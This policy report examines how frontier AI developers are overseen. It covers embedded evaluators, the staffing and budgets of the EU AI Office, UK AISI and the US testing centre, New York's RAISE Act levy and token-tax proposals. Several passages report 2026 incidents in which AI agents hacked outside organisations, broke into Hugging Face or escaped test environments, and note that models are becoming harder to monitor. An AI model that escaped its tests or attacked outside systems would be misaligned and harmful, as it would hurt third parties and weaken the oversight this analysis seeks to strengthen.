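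Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many ties to the industry, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside if they applied to it.

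Anthropic has compared its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Its evaluators get a desk and a laptop, as bank examiners do, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can ask them to leave. A developer's attitude to outsiders can also change quickly. In a recent example given by Martino Lena, Anthropic did not let AISI test its Mythos 5.1 model before release, then committed to embedded evaluators days later. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but in each case Anthropic itself decided whether to let outsiders in.

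Critics found OpenAI's terms weaker still. Von Arx told MPR News that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging app where staff discuss their work. If an employee outside an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule may well deter employees from reporting embarrassing information. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

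An assessor that takes fees from a developer may hesitate to offend it, but one that refuses them needs money from donors or a government. METR and Transluce refused payment for work described here but accepted free computing. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

Gyges is right that these bodies cannot compel a developer, whereas the European Commission can order access and fine a company that refuses. Their checks can still be useful. The public knows more about Anthropic's research now than it did in the summer because of METR. A government could use such findings as long as it did not depend on a single group for them, the way French kings depended on their tax farmers.

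### Proposed remedies

Some of the proposals are meant to make the work itself easier to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that outside evaluators try to verify or disprove them. The claims need to be specific enough to investigate, such as "our training does not reward models for escaping oversight" rather than "our models are safe." Apollo warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings when making decisions.

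Other proposals concern disclosure. Transluce will describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so that readers can see what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Martino Lena wants the EU's AI Office to publish a list of the points at which developers make judgement calls, such as how to score a refusal. Developers would then have to explain each decision in a way that lets outsiders compare companies. Both ideas require few resources, but they would expose a weak audit without strengthening it.

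The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed changing who chooses the auditor. In its 2026 paper *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh object that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests by the developers or by firms the developers pick. They contrast this with public companies' accounts, which outside auditors check under an independent board with government oversight.

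Garcia and Siegel Singh's clearinghouse would be a federal body that directly oversees auditing firms. It would accredit firms that met minimum standards, help fund new ones with fees that developers chose to pay, and assign an auditor to each developer. Auditors would have less reason to please developers, because developers could not reward them with the next contract. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer this to having a federal agency do the audits, partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have limited the independence and expertise of such agencies.

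Assigning auditors neutrally would address one of the main objections to the present system. But the fees are voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad audit could decline to join. Accreditation also requires standards, and if Cotra is right, nobody can yet write good ones for the risks that worry her most. A clearinghouse could begin by accrediting firms for better-understood tasks, such as security checks and confirming that a company ran the tests it promised.

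The shortage of auditors would also limit what the clearinghouse could do at first. If only a handful of groups can examine a frontier model, and most of them have already worked with its developer, the clearinghouse will have few neutral auditors to assign. Funding for new firms should help over time, but those firms would have to compete with developers for the same small group of specialists.

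## What staff and money do AI oversight bodies have, and is money what holds them back?

Private assessors can examine a frontier AI developer only on terms that the developer accepts, so governments have set up their own oversight bodies. The American body is short of money. The British body is much better funded but has no legal right to test a company's models. The EU's AI Office has that right, but its main difficulty has been hiring people with the skills to use it.

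Public funds pay for all three, whereas New York plans to charge developers for its new office.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | US testing centre (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers over developers | Since 2 August 2026: can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines | None of its own; works by agreement | None of its own; works by agreement |
| Source of funds | EU budget | General taxation | Annual appropriation by Congress |
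| Budget | €46.5 million at the start (reported autumn 2025) | £100 million at launch in 2023; roughly £60 million a year (estimate from a November 2026 report); a further £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million for fiscal 2026; $28 million requested for fiscal 2027 |
| Staff | More than 140 in the whole Office, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them technical (June 2026) | About 250, including about 90 technical staff (August 2025) | A pending bill would allow up to 15 specially paid experts (June 2026) |
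| Recent work | Formal questions to developers (August 2026); questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (reported November 2026) | Tests of models before release; research on how to oversee them | Tests of models; had stopped publishing its reports by August 2026 |

### Counting the EU's staff

Press reports put the AI Office's staff at 36, about 40, 71 or more than 140, because they count different parts of it. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the whole Office employed more than 140 people. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, and that most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

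Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported on 28 July that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. The Commission official who spoke to Soares said the safety team had 38. All three counts probably describe the same unit, and people joining or leaving could explain the differences.

The figure of 71 comes from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, published as the new powers took effect. It includes about 40 people in the safety unit, which tests models, so the unit that handles regulation and compliance must have just over 30. The other half of the Office has different jobs, such as supporting innovation, so about 70 people supervise the companies that make general-purpose models.

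The Commission expects roughly 40 more posts across the two units during 2027, which would bring them to about 110. The policy group Pour Demain thinks that is too few. In a report that Christoph cites, it recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had already asked for 200 staff in the compliance and safety units.

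How many people the Office needs depends on what it tries to do. If a full audit of one developer takes six people a year, as estimated earlier, a unit of 36 could audit six developers a year, about as many as there are at the frontier, but it would have no time for anything else. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article from autumn 2025, counted well over 100 responsibilities for the Office as a whole. The EU has since added the supervision of AI products built by the same company as the underlying model, and of AI built into very large platforms and search engines.

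### What the EU can order, and what it has asked

The AI Act gives the Commission three powers over the developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and reports on a model. Under Article 92, it can examine the model, for example if its scientific panel of 60 independent experts warns of a serious risk. Under Article 93, it can tell the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk, and in the worst case to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

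The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before it uses Article 92 or 93. If the company offers during that dialogue to fix a serious risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of 500 million euros. A start-up with a turnover of 100 million euros could therefore be fined up to 15 percent of its turnover, while a company as large as Alphabet could be fined at most 3 percent.

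Article 91 takes little work for a small office to use because the developer does most of the work of answering. Article 92 requires the Office to supply evaluators or find outside experts, then spend weeks or months on a single model. As might be expected, the Office began with questions. Mätzler reports that in the first round, in August, the Office sent extra questions to developers whose models pose a "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over a model.

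The Office also collects information inexpensively from other people, through separate channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build products on a developer's model. According to Christoph, developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice can expect fewer requests than those that did not. This saves staff time, but it means the Office looks less closely at companies because they signed a document.

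The safety incidents of 2026 gave the Office its first hard cases. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a November report by Rapporteur that the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what each company had changed in its risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

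The developers know the answers to these questions much better than the Commission does. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA object that the most demanding duties in the EU's rules depend on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, such as how much computing power a company has used or how its models scored in tests. They also ask the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and market withdrawals where necessary.

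The criticism fairly describes the first four months, when the enforcement steps that became public were mostly questions. But four months is a short time, and a regulator would normally ask for documents before sending anyone to examine a model. The stronger test will be whether the Office carries out its own evaluation in 2027, once some of the new staff have arrived.

### Britain's institute works by agreement

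AISI is the largest of the three bodies. According to Transformer, it employed around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It cannot compel developers to do anything. Transformer noted in autumn 2025 that Britain had no law equivalent to the AI Act. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says AISI's new money will pay for testing, research and technical standards, none of which obliges a company to cooperate.

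Companies can refuse AISI's requests, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, and AISI has no legal power to compel them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. This may be partly because companies are more willing to open their models to researchers than to officials who might punish them for the results.

AISI is well funded for a testing body. It started with £100 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which implies that AISI gets roughly $80 million, or £60 million, a year. The extra £120 million would double that if spent over two years, or raise it by half if spent over four.

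Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the new money to growing alarm about AI safety after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. In Tilly's account, wars similarly drove up kings' budgets. This comparison is an inference, and the next few years' budgets will show whether AISI's funding stays at the higher level, as taxes often did after a war.

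Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reports that the government's October budget set aside more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology companies. AISI's £120 million makes up about a sixth of that.

### Free computing for the biosecurity lab

The same package included £165 million to protect Britain against biological threats. Of this, £100 million will pay for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track dangerous diseases. The other £65 million will go towards monitoring and medical countermeasures.

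OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab up to £200 million between them. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that none of it is cash. OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and credits for using its models, along with access to relevant models. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical help.

The companies' stated contributions to the lab are up to twice the government's. The contributions probably cost the companies less than that, because a developer can value its credits at the price it charges customers while paying only for the electricity and chips. The lab may still be unable to do the same work without these companies, because few other suppliers have models of the same quality.

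The lab will not audit developers, so the gift does not fund oversight. However, the ministers who depend on OpenAI and Anthropic for a national laboratory are also responsible for AISI, which tests both companies' models. These ministers may hesitate to propose a law that the companies dislike. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the EU checks outside experts for ties of this kind.

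### America's small testing centre

The Biden administration created the American centre as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the Commerce Department and developed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory for measurement and technical standards.

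Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received the same amount in each of the previous two years. Over those three years, frontier models went from answering questions to working for hours on their own. At $250,000 per employee, including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing. At the costs assumed earlier, it would pay for one-year audits of three developers if the auditors earned government salaries, or of one developer if they earned what developers pay.

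The centre also has much to do besides auditing. A March presentation by NIST (2026) lists the centre's main aims, which include spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, and tracking competition with China. Of the listed aims, supporting the secure deployment of American AI comes closest to checking what developers do.

Hardly anyone in the debate thinks $10 million is enough. In April, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and about two dozen other organisations wrote to Congress to ask for more. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News, though a company might be less willing to support an agency that could fine it.

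The President's budget request for fiscal 2027 would raise the centre's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). Other sources give a slightly lower starting figure of $10 million. The same request would cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Part of that cut comes from removing local projects that members of Congress had added to the 2026 budget, but NIST would still lose 28 percent if those projects were excluded. The administration was therefore willing to increase funding for AI testing while cutting the rest of NIST.

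Congress is considering a separate bill, H.R. 9363, that would give the centre a permanent basis in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved it unanimously in June. The bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which is less than the President requested. The centre would receive none of this money until Congress also passed an appropriation.

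The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it. The chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Obernolte told a hearing that the right amount was probably close to $100 million a year.

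There is strong evidence that the American centre is short of money. Congress has kept the centre's budget flat while its work has grown, the President has asked for more, and the centre's supporters in both parties think even the proposed increase is too small. The United States can afford $100 million, but its government has so far chosen to spend the money on other things.

### Withdrawing a model without an audit

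The US government did not need a large testing centre to act against a frontier developer in June 2026. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls are rules on which goods and technologies a company may supply to foreigners. The models returned on 1 July.

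OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but according to the Lawfare analysis, the result is a licensing system in practice.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has a much larger budget than the testing centre. The Senate Appropriations Committee lists $235 million for it in fiscal 2026, more than twenty times what the centre received, and the committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million for fiscal 2027. These figures suggest that Congress will pay for enforcement when it sees a threat from foreign adversaries, but they do not measure what the government spends on supervising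 developers, because the bureau has to control many technologies besides AI.

The episode weakens the idea that a government must build a skilled inspectorate before it can control AI companies. One department used an existing law that was not specific to AI, needed no new budget, and got a developer to give up its best products within days.

But withdrawing a model is much simpler than auditing its developer. Officials cannot learn from a withdrawal order whether a company ran the tests it promised, or whether its staff ignored a bad result. They also need technical advice to decide which models are dangerous and when a company has fixed the problem. Without enough evaluators of their own, they have to rely on the developer, its competitors or their own political instincts, and could easily stop a safe model and miss a dangerous one.

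### Pay scales and slow hiring

The EU's AI Office has less money and fewer staff than the UK's AISI. Transformer, using figures from the Center for Future Generations, compares AISI's initial £100 million with €46.5 million for the AI Office, less than half as much. By late summer 2025, AISI had about 250 staff and the AI Office had more than 125. Both ratios are close to two to one, which might suggest that each body hired as many people as it could afford.

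However, AISI had advantages besides its budget. It could pay more than the usual civil service salary, recruit people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, and avoid much of the normal bureaucracy. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that it worked like a start-up inside government. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of AISI's lead came from its budget.

The AI Office's vacancies are better evidence. In autumn 2025 it had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Applications for the adviser's job closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, until around the time its enforcement powers began in August 2026. When an advertised post stays empty, the employer usually has the money for it but has been unable to find or hire someone.

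The Office has also grown more slowly than planned. In autumn 2025 it had 125 staff and expected to add 35 by the end of the year, which would have made 160. The following June it had just over 140, a net gain of roughly 15 people in nine months. At that pace, the 40 posts planned for 2027 would take two years to fill.

Recent job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with very low taxes. That is good pay in most European professions, but frontier developers offer many times as much. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the EU's rigid pay scales leave little room to compete. A bigger budget alone would not solve this. If the rules set the salary for each grade, doubling the budget would pay for twice as many people at the same salary, which specialists who have already refused it would probably still refuse.

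The Commission hires only EU citizens and tries to keep a balance among the 27 member states. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said there are few European AI experts, and that many move to the United States or prefer other European cities to Brussels. Hiring also takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said some candidates took other jobs while they waited. At least two members of the AI Office moved to AISI in 2025.

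A faster hiring procedure would cost the EU very little. Higher salaries for a few dozen specialists would cost more, but still a tiny share of the EU's budget, and it would be harder to persuade other officials to accept the exception. Hiring rules therefore seem to be a bigger obstacle for the EU than the total budget, though the posts planned for 2027 also depend on that year's budget. The Office has still attracted some strong people, including researchers from Google, Oxford and AISI.

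The United States has a similar problem. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told the July hearing that people who can test advanced models could easily earn more in private companies. He wanted the centre to bring in talented people for limited periods of government service, or "tours of duty".

H.R. 9363 would make this easier by letting the centre pay certain experts as much as the Vice President earns. But the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) limits the higher pay to 15 people, enough for two and a half of the six-person teams assumed earlier. Obernolte proposed removing the limit and then withdrew that amendment too. If the limit stays, a $100 million budget would cover many more computers and staff on ordinary government salaries, but no more than 15 experts at the higher rate.

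### Political direction in Washington

The American centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired one and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. ABC News reported in November that the centre still had no permanent director, and that the head of its parent institute was doing the job in addition to his own.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, around April to manage the centre jointly. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

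In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Caroline Siegel Singh, who co-wrote the clearinghouse proposal described earlier, said she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts making such decisions. Others thought that being close to the President could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

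Both sides could be right. An office with the President's attention can get other departments to listen, but it will find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses him or a company he favours. No public evidence shows that the White House has changed any of the centre's findings, and many of the reports about its role rely on unnamed officials.

By August 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. Without those reports, outsiders have no good way to tell whether its conclusions are independent. A larger budget would let the centre run more tests, but would not make it publish the results. H.R. 9363 would not either, because it lets the director decide whether to release an evaluation.

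There is much less evidence of political direction for the EU and the UK. The AI Office and AISI are both part of governments, so neither is fully independent. The Commission, for example, both supervises AI developers and negotiates with Washington about global AI rules, so it could be tempted to delay a fine during the talks. That risk comes from how the Office is organised, and nothing reported so far shows that the Commission has delayed a fine for this reason.

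### Access and gaps in the law

Before August 2026 the EU also depended on developers' invitations for access to models. When Anthropic's Mythos model caused alarm earlier that year, the company offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Virkkunen said in her June reply that access would become mandatory, where necessary, once the Office had its full powers. Reliance on invitations therefore still limits the other two bodies, but no longer the EU.

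Euronews reported doubts about whether the AI Act, which exempts testing before release, covers models that escape from a test environment. Some of the worst incidents of 2026 began in developers' own tests. The Commission can ask OpenAI and Anthropic what happened, and they may answer fully. But if a court decided that the Act did not apply, the Commission could not fine them for an escape, however many evaluators it employed, unless legislators changed the law.

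Access is AISI's most important limit. Its budget of about $80 million a year could pay for full audits of ten developers, more than there are at the frontier, even if it matched the developers' salaries. But it needs a company's permission to begin an audit. Parliament could give it a right to enter and inspect for very little money. AISI might then lose some goodwill, since developers would probably become more careful about what they told it voluntarily.

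The American bill, H.R. 9363, would write the voluntary approach into law. The centre would evaluate models through voluntary agreements and would have no power to make rules or enforce them. It could not publish information from a developer without the developer's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the activity it concerned.

Those terms would encourage companies to cooperate, which helps a body that cannot compel them. They also make the centre very unlike the English excise, where an officer's measurements determined the brewer's bill. Raising the centre's budget to $100 million, as Obernolte wants, would pay for more and better tests, but developers would still decide which of their unreleased models to submit.

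## Can AI developers be charged for their own supervision?

From 1 January 2027, New York will charge frontier AI developers for their supervision. Its amended RAISE Act makes the largest developers pay the running costs of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already charges the banks and insurers it supervises. The EU has charged large online platforms for their supervision since 2023, and Meta and TikTok sued the European Commission over how it calculated their fees.

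### What New York's law requires

The charge applies to large frontier developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines these as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Department charges these companies "in pro rata shares" for all the direct and indirect costs of administering the law. The law does not say what the shares should be proportional to, so the Department could divide the costs equally, or by revenue, computing power or number of users in New York.

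The choice of how to charge developers affects what the Department will learn about the industry. Every two years, a developer must file a statement with its business names, addresses, main owners and three contact people. That is enough to bill every developer equally, but not to charge by revenue or computing power. The law lets the Department demand more information in the statement. The Department will need to know something about revenue and computing power anyway, to tell which companies are above the thresholds.

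A developer that fails to file can owe a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company covered. A developer that does not pay its share can owe a penalty equal to the unpaid assessment. The stronger sanction is that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed its statement and paid.

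Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026. The new office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that its first full-time employee, announced on 21 September, was Marc Gilman, a lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later the state's Attorney General announced a separate unit to enforce the law in court, where penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

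The levy will fund an office, DIGIT, that mostly reads what developers send it. DIGIT registers developers, reviews the reports they must send within 72 hours of a critical safety incident, and receives summaries, normally quarterly, of the risks from models they use internally. From 2028 it must also publish an annual report. The law does not give it the right to test models. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the original bill would have made large developers hire outside auditors. Legislators removed that requirement, and they added the levy only in the final version. California's law has no levy.

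The law does not set a budget for the office or cap what it may charge. At $250,000 per employee, the figure assumed earlier for a government auditor, an office of 20 people would cost $5 million, or $1 million each if five developers paid equal shares. The costs that developers can be charged for may also be hard to separate from the office's other costs. When Hochul announced DIGIT, the National Law Review described its job as overseeing digital safety and technology governance generally, but the levy covers only the RAISE Act. Someone will have to decide how much of a shared manager's salary to charge to developers, who may dispute the answer.

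The levy also depends on the law surviving. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the New York and California laws could be prime targets. A White House official told Spangler's newspaper that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy. In mid-November New York was still preparing to enforce the law on schedule. If a court struck down the law, the office would lose its income along with its powers, whereas an office funded by general taxation could at least keep its staff while legislators wrote a new law.

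### How the EU bills online platforms

The Digital Services Act puts the European Commission in charge of supervising online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and makes their owners pay for that supervision. Each year the Commission estimates what supervision will cost in the year ahead and divides that amount among the services in proportion to their average monthly users in the EU. It charges in advance, so it has the money before it does the work.

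The Act also caps the fee at 0.05 percent of a company's worldwide net income in the previous financial year. Net income is what remains after all costs and taxes, so a company that made a loss pays nothing, and the other companies cover its share. Meta publicly called this unfair because a loss-making company can have a huge number of users and need more supervision than a profitable one.

Press reports put the total at about 45 million euros in the first round and 58 million in the second. The first round therefore raised almost as much as the AI Office's starting budget of 46.5 million euros.

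### What Meta and TikTok won

The Commission set the first fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in November 2023. Meta and TikTok sued, disputing the Commission's user counts and its procedure. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions in two judgments (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, press release, 2025).

The Commission had developed a common method for counting users, based on data from outside companies, and attached it to each company's bill. The court held that a method so essential to the fee should have been set out in a delegated act, not in decisions addressed to individual companies. A delegated act is a general rule that the Commission adopts under powers the law gives it, and that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block.

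Meta and TikTok won on procedure, but the court found no error in their obligation to pay. According to de la Vega (2025), in *General Court annuls implementing decisions determining the supervisory fee*, the court also upheld the Commission's right to use a single method for every platform and found nothing unlawful in its use of the outside data. The court kept the annulled bills in force for up to 12 months after its judgments became final, so that the Commission could adopt the method properly and issue new bills.

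The Commission called this a formal correction and said it would adopt a delegated act within the time allowed. De la Vega notes that it could also put the method into its existing regulation on fees. If nobody appealed, the judgments became final around 20 November 2025, and the Commission had until about the same date in 2026. On that timetable, settling one year's bill could take three years.

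Judging from the European case, New York could face a similar argument. Its courts do not apply EU law, but the state generally requires its agencies to adopt general rules through a public procedure. If the Department of Financial Services chose a formula and announced it only on the first bills, a developer could object that the Department had made a rule without following that procedure. It would be safer to publish the formula as a regulation before sending any bills.

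The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose AI models but does not let it charge them for supervision, so the AI Office still depends on the EU's budget. Google pays a fee under the Digital Services Act, but that fee covers supervision of its search engine, not of its AI models.

The EU does not routinely charge companies for their supervision. In July 2025 the Commission had no plans for a supervisory fee under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition by the largest technology companies. A levy on AI developers would probably require the Parliament and the member states to amend the AI Act, since the court held the Commission closely to the powers the law gave it.

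### Dividing the cost of 160 people

Suppose the EU created a levy to pay for the 160 staff that Pour Demain recommended for supervising general-purpose models. At €250,000 each, including overheads, they would cost €40 million a year. The table divides this cost among five imaginary developers. A and B are large technology companies that make most of their money from other products. C and D are growing quickly and spend more than they earn. E is small and barely profitable.

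| Developer | Revenue | Net income | Equal shares | By revenue | By revenue, with a cap of 0.05% of net income | After A and B cover the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €350 billion | €100 billion | €8 million | €28 million | €28 million | €31.0 million |
| B | €100 billion | €20 billion | €8 million | €8 million | €8 million | €8.9 million |
| C | €30 billion | loss of €5 billion | €8 million | €2.4 million | €0 | €0 |
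| D | €15 billion | loss of €3 billion | €8 million | €1.2 million | €0 | €0 |
| E | €5 billion | €0.2 billion | €8 million | €0.4 million | €0.1 million | €0.1 million |
| Total | | | €40 million | €40 million | €36.1 million | €40 million |

Equal shares are easy to calculate and leave little to argue about, but they cost E 0.16 percent of its revenue and A only about 0.002 percent. A developer with revenue of €500 million would pay 1.6 percent, enough to make a young company hesitate to grow past the threshold.

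Dividing the bill in proportion to revenue charges every company 0.008 percent of its revenue. A might still object, because it would pay 70 percent of the bill for supervising what may be a small part of its business. The regulator could count only revenue from AI, but then it would have to decide how much of A's advertising or cloud income came from AI, and A's accountants would know much more about that than the regulator.

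The cap cuts E's bill to €100,000 but does not affect A or B, whose limits are €50 million and €10 million. C and D owe nothing because they made a loss, although they may be training models as dangerous as A's. If A and B were not in the scheme, the cap would limit the whole levy to €100,000, less than half the cost of one employee.

A fee cap based on net income makes some sense for online platforms, since it spares struggling companies. It works poorly for frontier AI developers, which may be losing money because they spend so much on training the models that need supervision. A cap based on revenue would protect small companies without exempting C and D.

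### Taxing the use of AI

A tax on the use of AI could draw on millions of customers instead of a handful of developers. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue for research on a "token tax". Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes, and many developers charge for them. Under a 10 percent token tax, a developer that bills a customer one dollar for tokens would owe the government 10 cents.

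The tax is meant to replace lost taxes on wages, not to fund inspectors. If AI systems do work that people used to do, governments will collect less income tax. Irwin and colleagues take from the economists Korinek and Lockwood a formula for the largest share of national output that taxes on labour can raise:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly people's taxable earnings respond to tax. If ε is 1 and capital's share is 40 percent, labour taxes can raise at most 37.5 percent of output. If capital's share rises to 80 percent, the limit falls to about 17 percent.

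Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment in AI. Someone who buys a chatbot subscription for home use would pay the tax, but a business that supplies a chatbot to other businesses would not. This exempts a great deal of AI use, but a regulator costs little by comparison. A 10 percent tax on €400 million of use a year would pay for all 160 staff in the example above. But the money would go to the treasury, so the regulator would still have to ask the legislature for it every year unless the law reserved a share.

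A token tax would also need people to check it. Customers see a model's output but not how many tokens it used, so a developer can misreport the number. Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud companies whose computers run the models do the checking. A cloud company would first test the reported count without examining the model itself. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, and if that failed too, it would look inside the system.

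Measurement is harder than it was for excise officers, who had a gallon defined by law. Two models can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the number also varies with the language. Irwin and colleagues therefore propose separate rates for different families of models.

Cloud companies would be awkward tax inspectors because some of them build frontier models themselves. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same rules to a company that does both, so it would in effect audit itself. Even a scrupulous cloud company would keep most of what it learned, much as tax farmers knew more about a tax than the king who leased them the right to collect it. The government would gain revenue but less of the knowledge that comes from collecting it. The comparison with tax farming is an inference, as Irwin and colleagues do not discuss it.

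They do consider taxing computing operations instead of tokens. They rate both taxes as easy to audit but think a computing tax is more likely to slow innovation. For a safety regulator, a computing tax may still be the better choice, since it could cover training as well as use. A developer that kept its most capable model for its own researchers would sell no tokens from it and so owe no token tax.

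Irwin and colleagues also worry that governments could stop caring about citizens once most of their revenue comes from AI rather than people's work. They compare this to oil states. Tilly similarly wrote that governments living on export income had less reason to consult their people. Irwin and colleagues propose passing a token tax early, while governments still need their citizens. This may not help, because a successful token tax would make the government depend more on AI revenue.

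### For and against a levy

A levy can give a regulator a much steadier income than an annual vote. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, charges them for its work. Crowdfund Insider's *OCC Reduces Assessment Rates For National Banks And Federal Savings Associations* (2026) reports that the office will cut its main rates by 25 percent in 2027, after building a surplus well beyond its budget needs. Congress, by contrast, has kept the American AI testing centre's budget flat.

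Politicians can still influence the budget of an agency that charges fees. New York's Department of Financial Services bills the companies it supervises, yet its acting superintendent appeared before state legislators in February to discuss the governor's budget (Asrow, 2026, *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). Legislators who dislike a regulator can also change the law that allows it to charge fees.

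A levy on so few developers would also be less stable than a levy on banks. If A left the scheme in the example above, the other four companies' revenue-based bills would more than triple, or the regulator would have to dismiss most of its staff. Officials would notice this even if A never threatened to leave. Sharing costs equally would reduce the dependence on A, but E would then pay as much as a company 70 times its size.

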